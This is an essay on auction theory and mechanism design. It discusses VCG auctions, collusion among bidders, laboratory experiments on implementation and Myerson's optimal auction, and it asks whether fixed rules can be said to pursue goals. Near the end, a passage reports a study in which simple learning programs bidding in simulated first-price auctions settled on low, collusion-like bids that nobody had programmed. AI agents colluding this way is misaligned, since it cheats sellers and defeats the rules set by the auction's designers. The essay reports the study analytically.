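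Suppose Ruth and Sam bid for two radio licences, A and B. Ruth reports 5 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 9 for the pair. Sam reports 3 for either licence and 6 for the pair. Giving Ruth both is worth 9, and the best split, with A for Ruth and B for Sam, is worth 8. Ruth gets both and pays 6, which is what Sam would have had without her. If she reports 7 for the pair instead of 9, the split is worth more. Ruth then pays 3 for A, because Sam would have had 6 without her and now has 3, and Sam pays 2 for B, because Ruth would have had 7 without him and now has 5.

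Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied the idea to goods that people share. For example, three neighbours might split the cost of a street lamp equally, paying 30 each. Two value the lamp at 20 and one at 60, so its total value of 100 exceeds its cost of 90 and they should build it. But the first two each lose 10 if it is built. The third neighbour therefore pays an extra 20, equal to their combined loss, which brings total contributions to 110. Clarke acknowledged that contributions could exceed the cost in this way.

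*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) considers a firm whose head allocates resources among divisions. The managers know more about their divisions than the head does, and they can gain by misinforming the head because each keeps their own division's profit. Groves has the head also pay each manager what the head expects all the other divisions to earn, less a fixed charge. A manager's income then rises and falls with the profit of the whole firm.

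### Why honest reports are best

The proof in Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* covers all such cases. Fix the reports of everyone except Ruth, honest or not. Let v(x) be the true value of outcome x to her and r(x) the value she reports.

1. If the auctioneer chooses x*, Ruth's gain is v(x*) minus her charge, which comes to v(x*) + W(x*) − max W.
2. The last term, max W, depends only on the others' reports, so she can't change it. She does best if the auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest v(x) + W(x).
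3. The auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest r(x) + W(x).
4. If she reports honestly, r is the same as v, and the auctioneer chooses exactly the outcome that is best for her. No other report can do better.

The argument holds whether or not the other bidders told the truth, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If everybody is honest, the outcome with the highest reported total value also has the highest actual total value.

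Ausubel and Milgrom also prove a version of an older converse theorem. Under weak assumptions about which values bidders can have, VCG is the only direct mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy, outcomes are always efficient, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, so a designer who insists on all three properties has no choice about the prices.

### The case for pursuit

Efficiency seems to be more than a by-product of this auction. The auctioneer gathers information about what each outcome is worth, adds up the total for each one and selects the outcome with the highest total. With ten licences and five bidders, there are nearly ten million ways of assigning all the licences, and any of them can be the efficient one, depending on the bids. Nobody wrote down in advance which assignment goes with which bids. The chosen assignments have only their highest totals in common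 from one auction to the next, and Bennett thinks a goal is needed to describe this kind of pattern.

A VCG auction has something in common with the bottle-raising robot that Pettit describes, since the bids change the figures in the auctioneer's computer, and those figures determine who gets what. The outcome also adjusts to new circumstances. If a government wants to stop one company from holding too much of the radio spectrum, it can rule out some assignments, and the same procedure finds the best one that remains. Ausubel and Milgrom show that bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy after such a change.

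Dennett's test of prediction also favours this view. Someone who knew the bidders' values could predict the winners by assuming that the auction aims at the highest total value, without knowing the payment rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, describes creating as much value as possible as the whole point of an auction, but this concerns what people hold auctions for, and an alarm clock also has a point in that sense. The auction's calculation is stronger evidence, because it ranks outcomes by the quantity that the designer cares about. But it uses the values that bidders report, which may differ from their true values.

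### When the losers collude

Vickrey said explicitly that his argument assumed "the absence of collusion among bidders". Ausubel and Milgrom show what can happen without this assumption. In their example, one bidder is willing to pay $2 billion for a pair of licences, and two others are each willing to pay $0.5 billion for a single licence.

Suppose that Ruth values two licences together at 10 and has no use for one alone. Sam and Tom each want one licence and value it at 4. If everyone bids honestly, Ruth gets both licences and pays 8. Now suppose Sam and Tom agree beforehand to bid 10 each. The auctioneer compares Ruth's 10 with their combined 20 and gives them one licence each. Without Sam, the highest total reported value for the other bidders would be 10. With him it is still 10, because Tom gets a licence for which he bid 10. Sam therefore pays nothing, and neither does Tom, for the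 same reason.

| Sam's bid | Tom's bid | Who wins | Sam pays | Tom pays | Reported total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Ruth | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | Sam and Tom | 6 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | Sam and Tom | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |

The last row is consistent with the proof. If Tom bids 4, Sam loses 2 by exaggerating, since he pays 6 for a licence worth 4. If Tom bids 10, Sam gets his licence free whether he bids 4 or 10. Exaggerating never helps Sam himself, but it lowers Tom's price from 6 to 0, and Tom's exaggeration does the same for Sam. Once they have agreed to exaggerate, neither can gain by breaking the agreement, and Ruth would have to bid more than 20, and pay 20, to get licences worth 10 to her. The dishonest bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium. VCG has an efficient equilibrium in dominant strategies, but like the mechanism of the firm that asked its workers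 whether they were fit, it also has equilibria that its designer would not have wanted.

Whether the auction pursues efficiency depends on whether it corrects this outcome, and it does not. The auctioneer has correctly chosen the highest reported total. Had the licences really been worth 10 each to Sam and Tom, the same bids would have been honest and the same outcome efficient, with an actual total of 20. Ausubel and Milgrom also discuss this honest case, because the seller earns nothing from two valuable licences. The auctioneer receives identical bids in both cases, so the rule must produce identical outcomes, even though the participants lose a fifth of the value they could have had when the bids are false.

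A single bidder can do the same damage. Suppose Sam wants both licences and values them at 4 each. If the auctioneer can't check identities, Sam can register under two names and bid 10 under each.

Clarke expected less trouble from collusion. He thought that people would make side agreements only to reduce the amount by which their payments exceeded the cost, and that these agreements would leave the quantity of the public good at its best level. But collusion can also lead the neighbours to build a street lamp they shouldn't. Suppose that two neighbours value the lamp at 35 each and the third values it at 5. Their total value of 75 is less than the cost of 90, so they shouldn't build it. But if the two who want it both claim to value it at 100, the lamp is built, neither pays an extra charge, and each gains 5. The third pays 30 for a lamp worth 5 to him.

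Sam and Tom can profit from colluding only because Ruth needs both licences. If each licence were worth 5 to her separately, they could still win by bidding 10, but each would pay 5, more than a licence is worth to them. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can never profit from this kind of collusion when all the bidders regard the items as *substitutes*, meaning that a higher price for one never reduces their demand for another. With even one bidder like Ruth, such collusion can be profitable for some values of the other bidders.

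Reported and actual values can also differ when nobody is lying. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a company that values one licence at $1 billion and a pair at $2 billion but has only $1.2 billion to spend. A rival values one licence at $800 million. If a third company turns out not to want any, the first company should get both. But if it bids $1 billion for a single licence and its whole budget of $1.2 billion for the pair, splitting the licences between it and the rival gives the highest reported total, $1.8 billion. The auctioneer therefore splits them, and the actual total is $1.8 billion instead of $2 billion.

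### Being deceived

Someone who thinks the auction pursues efficiency can say that Sam and Tom deceived it. People who have been deceived still have goals. If someone has switched the labels in a medicine cabinet, a nurse may give a patient the wrong drug while trying to make him well. If he relapsed, we wouldn't conclude that the nurse wanted him to, or that she had no goal.

However, the nurse would stop if she learned about the labels. She might also notice that the patient was getting worse and begin to wonder about the drug. The VCG rule can't respond to either kind of discovery, because its only inputs are the bidders' reports of what the licences are worth to themselves. Suppose that Ruth proves to the auctioneer, just before the award, that the licences are worth only 4 each to Sam and Tom. The rule still requires him to give them the licences.

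The VCG rule responds to changes in bids, whether or not the new bids are true. If Sam and Tom corrected their bids before the deadline, the auctioneer would replace the old numbers with the new ones and the outcome would change. The rule would respond in the same way if they replaced honest bids with false ones, so its response to corrections doesn't show that it responds to the truth. A nurse who finds two labels on a bottle can ask which is right, but the VCG calculation takes the latest figure as the value and has no way to treat it as wrong.

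Perhaps this asks too much, because some animals never learn that they have been fooled. But an animal that swallows grit instead of an insect is still hungry, so it hunts again even if it can't tell the two apart. The failure affects the animal, whereas Sam and Tom's success affects nothing in the auction.

The assumption of honesty is explicit in Groves's scheme. The head calculates the payments from what he should expect each division to earn, assuming that the managers have sent him their best information. Groves counts it as an advantage that the head "need not know the quality of this information". This is an advantage as long as each manager acts alone, because then they all have reason to be truthful. If they collude, the head may become suspicious, but his suspicion doesn't change how the payments are calculated.

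### Checking the reports

A designer could add checks. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all bids. This guards against a seller who invents a bid but not against bidders who misstate their values. In the United States, the penalty for rigging bids comes from outside the auction, under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. *Bidder collusion* (2006) notes that known cases involve only colluders who were caught, and that people who propose new auction formats seem to give collusion little attention.

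Suppose the authorities catch one pair of colluders in ten. Sam and Tom each gain 4 from their scheme, so a fine of more than 40 each should deter them. Such a fine makes honest reports, and therefore efficient outcomes, more likely. But if Sam and Tom collude anyway and are caught, they pay the fine and the licences stay where they are least useful instead of going to Ruth.

A larger change would be to add an inspector who finds out what the licences are really worth to each bidder and reassigns them if the auctioneer misallocated them. The auction and the inspector together would then correct losses of actual value, at least when the inspector's measurements were good. But they might still follow a fixed procedure that always reassigns misallocated licences, even when taking a licence away from a company would destroy most of the licence's value. A person who cared about total value would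 leave the licences alone in that case.

Groves describes another way to make use of actual value. If all the divisions' profits go to the head first, he can pay each manager a salary plus a share of what the firm actually earned. Two managers who exaggerated to obtain resources would then lose by it, even if nobody detected the lie. In Sam and Tom's case, a one-tenth share would be worth 0.8 to each of them after the lie and 1.0 after the truth. But the arrangement needs a head who can observe the profits, which an auctioneer usually can't do. It also works by changing what the managers want to report, while the head's method of allocating resources stays the same. Groves also notes that everyone shares the loss from one manager's bad decision, so the scheme does not distinguish managers who did well from those who did badly.

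### The verdict of each test

A single VCG auction fails the test of *correction after failure*. When the licences go to Sam and Tom, the participants get a total value of 8 when they could have had 10, and nothing in the rules responds to the shortfall. Measuring efficiency by reported value doesn't help, because the auctioneer has already chosen the highest reported total and so has nothing to correct. A series of auctions does better. If a website sells the same advertising space by VCG every morning, the space will move to a new advertiser when the bids change, much as a thermostat turns the heating back on. The series corrects for changes in reported value, but it corrects for changes in actual value only when the bids reflect them.

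The auction also fails the test of *counterfactual adaptation*. Suppose a careless clerk always delivers the painting to the second-highest bidder. Anyone who knew about the clerk and wanted Ruth to have the painting would list her second, but the rule still lists her first, and the painting goes to Sam. Bids change the outcome as inputs to a fixed policy, as the room's temperature does for a thermostat, while the test of Kenton and colleagues concerns the policy itself. The designer would have written a different rule after hearing about the clerk, so the auction and its designer pass the test together. Bidders who heard about the clerk might change their bids too, but to get the painting, not to raise the total.

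The auction does best on the test of *representation of the goal inside the system*. A computer that adds up the bids for each possible assignment contains a figure for the total, and that figure determines the outcome. The figure's meaning is less clear. It equals the actual total when the bids are honest, and one could say that the computer misrepresents the actual total as 20 after Sam and Tom lie. But the same program would work just as well on judges' scores at a dog show. The arithmetic doesn't make the numbers stand for value, and they track it only because bidders do best by bidding honestly. The test therefore supports saying that the system represents reported value, and represents actual value only through the bidders.

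Even this much depends on how someone carries out the rule. Vickrey imagined giving each bidder a set of dials, with electrical relays that would find the two highest bids. He also described a modified version of the Dutch flower market clock, on which the price starts high and falls. Each bidder presses a button when the price reaches their value. If Ruth, Sam and Tom were bidding, Ruth would press at 10, which would select her signal without showing it. Sam would press at 7, which would stop the clock and light up Ruth's name. She would get the painting for 7, as before, although the clock stores no list of bids, compares nothing and never calculates a total.

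## Does the social choice function belong to the rules, or to the rules and the participants together?

On Vickrey's modified clock, Ruth gets the painting for 7 only if she and Sam each press their button when the price reaches what the painting is worth to them. Every auction requires something of its bidders, though the requirement varies. No rule produces an outcome until somebody sends a message, so although economists say that the rules implement the function, it may belong to the rules and the participants together.

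### One function under several rules

Suppose only Ruth and Sam want the painting, and each one's value for it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each knows their own value but only the range of the other's. The painting is worth 0.8 to Ruth and 0.6 to Sam.

In a second-price auction, Ruth and Sam both bid their values and Ruth pays 0.6. In an *ascending auction*, where the price rises until one bidder is left, Sam drops out at 0.6 and Ruth again pays 0.6. In this auction, the auctioneer learns only that the painting is worth more than 0.6 to Ruth.

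A *first-price auction* is the ordinary sealed-bid sale, in which winners pay their own bids. Suppose Sam always bids half his value. His bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b from Ruth beats his with probability 2b. If her value is v, she gains v − b when she wins, and her average gain is

2b(v − b).

This is zero at b = 0 and at b = v, and highest halfway between them, so her best bid is v/2. The same reasoning applies to Sam if Ruth bids half her value, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. This is Vickrey's formula for two bidders, and he showed that there is no other equilibrium. Ruth bids 0.4, Sam bids 0.3, and Ruth wins.

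The ordinary *Dutch auction*, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, gives the same result. Both bidders must decide in advance how low to let the price go, and they learn nothing useful while they wait, so they face the same problem as in the first-price auction.

| Rule | What Ruth does | What Sam does | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | bids 0.8 | bids 0.6 | Ruth | 0.6 |
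| Ascending | stays in | drops out at 0.6 | Ruth | 0.6 |
| First-price | bids 0.4 | bids 0.3 | Ruth | 0.4 |
| Dutch | accepts at 0.4 | waits for 0.3 | Ruth | 0.4 |

All four rules in the table implement the function "give the painting to whoever values it most". If we count the price as part of the outcome, two of the rules implement one function and the other two implement another. The price varies from sale to sale but averages one third under every rule.

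The first-price rule compares 0.4 with 0.3, and neither number is anyone's value. Its comparison of bids agrees with a comparison of values only because Ruth and Sam both reduce their bids in the same proportion. We can write this as

f(θ) = g(m(θ)),

where m stands for what the participants do in state θ and g for what the rules do with their messages. In the second-price auction, m leaves the values as they are. In the first-price auction, m halves them.

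The halving can also be written into the rules. Suppose the auctioneer asks for values, gives the painting to whoever reports the higher value and charges that person half of the report. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2, so the average gain is r(v − r/2), which is highest at r = v. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and every outcome is the same as in the first-price auction. This is an example of the revelation principle. The definition of implementation requires only that g and m together yield f, so it is satisfied whether the halving happens in g or in m.

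### One rule, several functions

Now suppose Ruth is a richer collector. Her value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, while Sam's is still between 0 and 1, and both know this. The second-price auction works as before, since honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

In the first-price auction, bidding half one's value is no longer an equilibrium. If both bidders did this, Ruth would bid 1 when the painting was worth 2 to her, but Sam would never bid more than 0.5, so she could bid 0.5 and still be sure of winning. Once she bids less at high values, her bids lie closer together, so a small increase in Sam's bid adds more to his chance of winning, and he bids more than half his value.

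Maskin and Riley (2000) solved a family of cases like this one in *Asymmetric Auctions*. Scaled to these ranges, their formulas imply that Sam bids b when his value is 2b/(1 + ¾b²) and Ruth bids b when hers is 2b/(1 − ¾b²). Neither bids more than two thirds.

| Value of the painting | Sam's bid | Ruth's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | – | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | – | 0.57 |
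| 2.0 | – | 0.67 |

If the painting is worth 0.9 to Sam and 1.2 to Ruth, Sam wins with a bid of 0.55 against her 0.49. Over all possible values, Sam wins a third of the sales but values the painting more than Ruth does in only a quarter of them. So in one sale out of twelve, Sam gets the painting even though Ruth values it more, and the reverse never happens. The auctioneer has the same instructions as before and carries them out equally well.

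Unequal bidders don't always cause this trouble. Maskin and Riley also consider a weak bidder with values between 0 and 1 and a strong one with values between 2 and 3. The strong bidder has so much to gain from winning that she always bids 1, which the weak bidder can't profitably beat, so the painting always goes to the person who values it more.

What the bidders know can change the outcome even when their values stay the same. Vickrey worked out a case in which everyone knows one bidder's value. Suppose the painting is worth 0.8 to Ruth, Sam knows this, and she knows only that his value lies between 0 and 1. If Ruth's bid were predictable, Sam would bid just above it whenever that was profitable, so in equilibrium she picks her bid at random between 0.40 and 0.64. If the painting is worth 0.7 to Sam, he bids about 0.57 and, by Vickrey's formulas, wins roughly 72 per cent of the time. If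 Ruth's value had been private, she would have bid 0.40 and Sam 0.35, and she would have won for certain under the same rule.

Even the second-price rule depends on what surrounds it. It has a better claim than the first-price rule to contain the function, because it is efficient whatever the bidders know about each other. But Vickrey considers selling two identical items, one after the other, to bidders who each want only one. If the first sale is a second-price auction, nobody should bid their full value in it, because a bidder who loses can still buy the second item and may get it for less. With N similar bidders, each bids (N − 2)/(N − 1) of their value for the first item, which is half when there are three of them. As in the first-price auction, the items still go to the bidders who value them most if the bidders are similar but, Vickrey notes, tend not to if they aren't.

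### Bidding too much

All of this assumes that people find and play the equilibrium. Economists have tested that assumption in laboratories since the 1980s by giving participants artificial values, which the experimenters know, and paying winners their value minus the price in cash.

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Kagel, Harstad and Levin, 1987) compared auction formats in a setting where a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. That link doesn't affect the best strategy in a second-price auction, yet prices stayed about 11 per cent above the predicted level on average. In ascending auctions, where the prediction is the same, people overbid for a few rounds and then stopped.

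Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran a cleaner test with business and economics students at the University of Houston. In each round, the experimenters drew every bidder's value at random between $0 and $28.30. Groups of 5 or 10 then bid under one of three rules, in which the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. The third-price auction exists only in laboratories. In equilibrium with five bidders, each bids four thirds of their value, since the price is likely to be well below the winning bid. In theory, all three rules give the item to whoever values it most.

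| Five bidders | Predicted bid | Bids below value | Bids equal to value (within 5 cents) | Bids above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | four fifths of value | 92.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Second-price | value | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| Third-price | four thirds of value | 4.2% | 6.1% | 89.8% |

People respond to the price rule in the direction the theory predicts. But in the second-price auction, where the best bid is the easiest of the three to calculate, two thirds of the bids were too high. With ten bidders the share was 57.9 per cent. Practice helped little, and only 2 of the 21 people in these auctions bid exactly their value in at least the last five rounds.

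Kagel and Levin think that bidders imagine a higher bid will improve their chances without much affecting the price. Bidders seldom learn otherwise from experience, because about three quarters of the winners made money or broke even despite the overbidding. In an ascending auction, anyone who goes past their value and wins is certain to lose money, which may be why people learn there. Bidders therefore learn better in the ascending format, but the format itself works the same way in the last round as in the first.

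Bidders in the second-price auction overbid by about a dollar on average, whether their values were high or low. If everybody added exactly a dollar, the item would still go to the person who values it most, and that person would pay a dollar more than the theory predicts. But Kagel and Levin found that the amounts differed significantly from person to person. Someone who values the item at $14 and adds $2 will beat someone who values it at $15 and adds nothing. So in Houston the second-price rule implemented, at best, something close to the function that Vickrey designed it for. The rule did not adjust to the overbidding, but bidders changed their bids markedly when the experimenters replaced one price rule with another.

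### Three people and a coloured card

Auctions are simple compared with the mechanism Maskin used to prove his theorem, in which each participant announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. Critics have often called it too artificial to work. Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested a version of it with 60 participants at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona.

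The participants played in groups of three for ten rounds, and no group met twice. At the start of each round, an assistant drew a red, yellow or green card from a box, and everybody saw it. The colour determined whether each of three outcomes, a, b and c, was worth 500, 1,000 or 1,500 pesetas to each player. The social choice function to be implemented assigned a to red, c to yellow and b to green. Whatever the colour, this gives one player their favourite outcome, one their second choice and one their worst.

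The mechanism doesn't look at the card. Each player announces a colour, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3.

- If all three announce the same colour, they get the outcome that belongs to it.
- If exactly two agree, their colour usually decides, but one particular player can change the outcome by dissenting. When the other two announce red, this is player 1.
- If all three announce different colours, the sum of their numbers determines which player's outcome they get.

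If the card is red and everyone announces red, player 1 has no wish to dissent, because a is her favourite. If the card is yellow and all three announce red anyway, player 1 gets a, which she now likes least. She can get b, her favourite, by announcing yellow, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. As long as players don't choose their messages at random, every equilibrium produces the same outcome as honest announcements by everyone.

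The groups reached the right outcome in 68 rounds out of 100. A planner who couldn't see the card and always chose the outcome for the most common colour would have been right in at most 6 rounds out of 10 in any session, and usually in fewer. But in 55 of the 68 successful rounds, at least one player sent a message that was not part of an equilibrium.

One reason is that the player who gets the worst outcome has little incentive to be honest. If the card is red and the other two say so, player 2 gets her worst outcome whatever she announces. In two further sessions, Cabrales and colleagues therefore fined a player 100 or 200 pesetas for dissenting alone when the dissent did not change the outcome. The groups then reached the right outcome in 80 of 100 rounds, though 60 of these 80 still did not come from the equilibrium. The table gives the share of players who announced the true colour,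 by how they ranked the outcome that the function prescribes.

| | Their favourite | Their second choice | Their worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fine | 93% | 55% | 23% |
| With the fine | 90% | 66% | 44% |

It is puzzling that any of the players in the last column told the truth when there was no fine, since lying alone cost them nothing and lying paid if somebody else lied too. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people slightly prefer to be honest and slightly dislike risk, and they calculate that these two preferences would explain the choices. They admit that they devised this explanation to fit the results. If it is right, the mechanism produced the outcomes its function prescribes partly because the students liked being honest, a preference the theory does not include, and a group without that preference would have produced those outcomes less often under the same rules.

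The success rate showed no clear trend over the ten rounds, so the players did not gradually find the equilibrium. The success rate was higher with the fine, which the experimenters had written into the rules.

### Fines that people resent

Other mechanisms let participants move one after another and rely on heavy fines that nobody should ever have to pay. The best-known ones, designed by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, use *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which each participant does what is best from every point in the sequence onwards, including points they should never reach.

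Suppose a machine is worth nothing to its seller and either 20 or 10 to a buyer. Both of them know which, but no court can find out. They want the price to be 10 if the machine is worth 20, and 5 if it is worth 10. The buyer announces the value, and if he says 10, the seller may challenge him. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 15 and may then buy the machine for another 15. If he buys it, it must be worth 20 to him, so he lied and the seller receives the fine. If he declines, the seller has made a false accusation and also pays 15.

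If the machine is worth 20 and the buyer lies about it, a challenge leaves him with −10 if he buys and −15 if he declines, so he buys. The seller gets 30 by challenging him instead of 5, so she will. The buyer can foresee this and tells the truth, which leaves him with 10. If the machine is worth 10, a challenged buyer declines, so the seller does not challenge him. In both cases the price is correct and nobody pays a fine.

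The argument breaks down if the buyer resents the fine. Declining the machine loses him a further 5 but costs the seller 45. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found this kind of retaliation in laboratory tests of such mechanisms. The fines led people to punish those who had used arbitration legitimately. A seller who expects this has good reason not to challenge a buyer who lies, and the buyer then gains by lying.

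Fehr and colleagues also ran versions with a lower fine, with larger benefits and with intensive training. They found that a theory in which people return kindness for kindness and harm for harm explained their results, and they used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had found that Moore and Repullo's mechanism failed to produce honesty in a substantial number of cases, even when buyer and seller both knew the value perfectly.

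The fines in the original mechanism are meant to secure honesty, but in practice they made it less likely. A person trying to secure honesty who saw her threats making people vindictive would probably try something else. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening did, but the mechanism they had tested would have gone on imposing its fines indefinitely.

### Bidders that are programs

Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated repeated auctions between simple learning programs, which try different bids and come to favour those that have earned the most. The programs learned to bid competitively in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions they settled on low bids, as colluding bidders might, although nobody had programmed them to collude. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to the incentives in a first-price auction, where a bidder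 does best by outbidding its rival by only the smallest possible step. This makes it easy for the programs to drift back to low bids after experimenting. Bidding became more competitive when the programs were also told the lowest bid that would have won each auction.

The programs in this simulation adapt to the effects of their own bids, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. The auction rule cannot adapt, even when the price falls well below the bidders' values. It was the two economists who changed the information that bidders receive.

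### Does depending on others rule out pursuit?

An auction does not have efficiency as its goal just because it implements an efficient function. If it did, the first-price auction would have that goal while Ruth and Sam knew equally little about each other, and lose it once Sam found out what the painting was worth to Ruth. Nothing in the auction changes when Sam learns this, and it would be odd for a system to acquire or lose a goal because one person found out something about another.

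But this argument shows less than it may seem to, because people's success also depends on their surroundings. A gardener grows good tomatoes in a sunny year and poor ones in a wet year, yet her goal is the same in both, and we don't conclude that it belongs to her and the weather together. Likewise, the rules of an auction might have efficiency as their goal and sometimes fail to achieve it because the bidders are unhelpful.

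Unlike the auction, the gardener responds to the weather. In a wet summer she puts up a cover, and if that fails she may try another variety next year. In the experiments, the rules did not adjust in this way when people overbid, lied or took revenge. Instead, the experimenters introduced fines, extra information and new mechanisms.

This evidence has a weakness, because experimenters deliberately hold a rule fixed to measure its effects. A designer could write a rule that raised the fine whenever participants' reports conflicted too often, and that rule would respond to some failures without anyone changing it. The experiments are evidence about the rules that economists usually study, which do not respond to failures.

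The bidders and the rules produce the social choice function together, but this doesn't show that they pursue it together, because the bidders adapt to each other only for their own profit. When Ruth becomes the richer collector, she quickly lowers her bids because she is still likely to win, and Sam raises his in response. These adjustments send the painting to the person who values it less in one sale out of twelve. When the bidders are alike, their adjustments happen to keep their bids in the same order as their values, so the auction is efficient. In neither case would Ruth or Sam change a bid to get the painting to the person who values it most.

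## Does Myerson's optimal auction pursue revenue?

Ruth and Sam bid for their own profit, and the seller of the painting usually wants a profit too. An efficient auction does not always earn her the most. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) worked out which fixed rules earn her the most on average, so if fixed rules can pursue revenue, we should expect these to.

In the simplest case, Ruth is the only buyer. The painting is worth nothing to the seller, who knows only that Ruth's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller asks a price of p, Ruth buys with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, where the seller earns 1/4 on average. At that price, Ruth goes without the painting half the time, even though she values it more than the seller does. If the seller tried to avoid this by promising to accept any offer,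 Ruth would offer next to nothing.

### Virtual value

With several bidders, the seller can choose among many auction formats, but by the revelation principle she only needs to consider direct mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Suppose the bidders' values are independent of one another. Let q(v) be the probability that a bidder who reports v wins, averaged over the others' possible reports, and let t(v) be her average payment. If she reports honestly, her average gain is U(v) = v·q(v) − t(v).

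1. A bidder whose value is v but who reports s gains v·q(s) − t(s), which equals U(s) + (v − s)q(s). Honesty is best for her only if U(v) is at least this large.
2. The same must hold for a bidder whose value is s and who considers reporting v. If s is the lower value, the two conditions together give (v − s)q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)q(v).
3. So a bidder with a higher value must win at least as often, and U rises with v at the rate q(v). If a bidder with a value of about 0.6 wins 60 per cent of the time, for example, adding 0.01 to her value adds about 0.006 to her gain.
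4. The seller does best to leave nothing to a bidder with the lowest possible value. Any other bidder's gain is then the sum of these small increases up to her own value.
5. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) the density of values at v. If the seller sells more often to bidders with value v, she can collect v from each of them, and they occur with density f(v). But by step 4 she also adds to the gain of every bidder with a higher value, and such a bidder occurs with probability 1 − F(v).

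Dividing by f(v), the seller's net benefit from selling to a bidder with value v is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

Economists call φ(v) the bidder's *virtual value*. The seller's average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, counting zero when nobody wins. She should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep the painting if every virtual value is negative. The winner pays the lowest value that he could have reported and still won.

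If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = 2v − 1. This is negative below 1/2. Between similar bidders, whoever has the highest value also has the highest virtual value, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a *reserve price* of 1/2. The seller keeps the painting if nobody bids that much, and she never charges less. With two bidders the results are:

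| Values | Probability | Average price, no reserve | Average price, reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One above, one below | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | no sale |
| **Average revenue** | | **1/3** | **5/12** |

Virtual values give the same figures. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so without a reserve the winner's virtual value averages 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Replacing the negative virtual values with zero raises the average to 5/12.

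The reserve price raises the seller's expected revenue by 1/12 and halves the bidders' combined expected profit, a loss of 1/6. The seller gains only half of what the bidders lose because a quarter of the time the painting goes unsold and stays with the seller, who has no use for it.

### Irregular values and unequal bidders

The rule "sell to the highest virtual value" satisfies step 3 only if virtual values rise with values. Myerson calls a problem *regular* when they do. Suppose each bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 with probability 4/5 and between 1 and 2 otherwise, and is uniformly distributed within each range. The virtual value is then 2v − 1.25 in the lower range and 2v − 2 in the upper one, so a bidder with a value of 0.9 has a virtual value of 0.55, while a bidder with a value of 1.1 has only 0.2. If the seller still applied the rule, the second bidder would do better by reporting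 0.9, so truthful reporting would no longer be an equilibrium.

Myerson smooths the virtual values so that all the values around the drop get the same priority. In this example, every value between 0.875 and 1.25 gets a priority of 0.5, and the seller draws lots between bidders in that range. To maximise revenue, she must sometimes choose at random between a bidder who values the painting at 0.9 and one who values it at 1.2.

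When bidders differ, maximising revenue may even require the seller to favour the bidder with the lower value. Let Ruth again be the richer collector, with values between 0 and 2, while Sam's lie between 0 and 1. Her virtual value is 2v − 2 and his is 2v − 1. If the painting is worth 1.2 to her and 0.9 to him, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.8, so Sam wins and pays 0.7. He also won at these values in a first-price auction, but only because he bid closer to his value than she did. Here, the seller deliberately handicaps Ruth. Myerson explains that this discourages a bidder like her from understating a high value.

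### Revenue, virtual value and outcomes

The seller aims for high average revenue over all the values the bidders might have. In the general case, the auctioneer calculates virtual values. The auction implements a social choice function that assigns a winner and payments to each combination of values. The theory closely connects the revenue, the virtual values and the social choice function, but they are different.

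Suppose the painting is worth 0.9 to Ruth and 0.6 to Sam, and both ranges are again 0 to 1. Ruth pays 0.6, though the seller would have liked to charge her 0.9. Her virtual value is 0.8, an amount nobody pays or receives. Virtual values and payments are equal only on average, over all possible sales.

The aim does not determine a unique function either. In a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, a bidder whose value v is above the reserve bids v/2 + 1/(8v) in equilibrium, so Ruth would win and pay about 0.59 instead of 0.60. The average revenue is still 5/12 because, as Myerson proved, it depends only on who gets the item in each state and on what a bidder with the lowest possible value gains. A seller who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one function to the other.

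Myerson's auction does worse than VCG on the test of whether the system represents its goal, because VCG's calculation includes a figure for total reported value. A clerk running Myerson's auction for similar bidders needs only the bids and a reserve price of 1/2. The seller averaged over hypothetical sales to set that price, but the clerk never calculates the average. With unequal bidders, the clerk needs virtual values. These come closer to representing what the seller wants, because each is the benefit to her of selling to a particular bidder. But that benefit is itself an average, and it is correct only if the seller's probabilities are.

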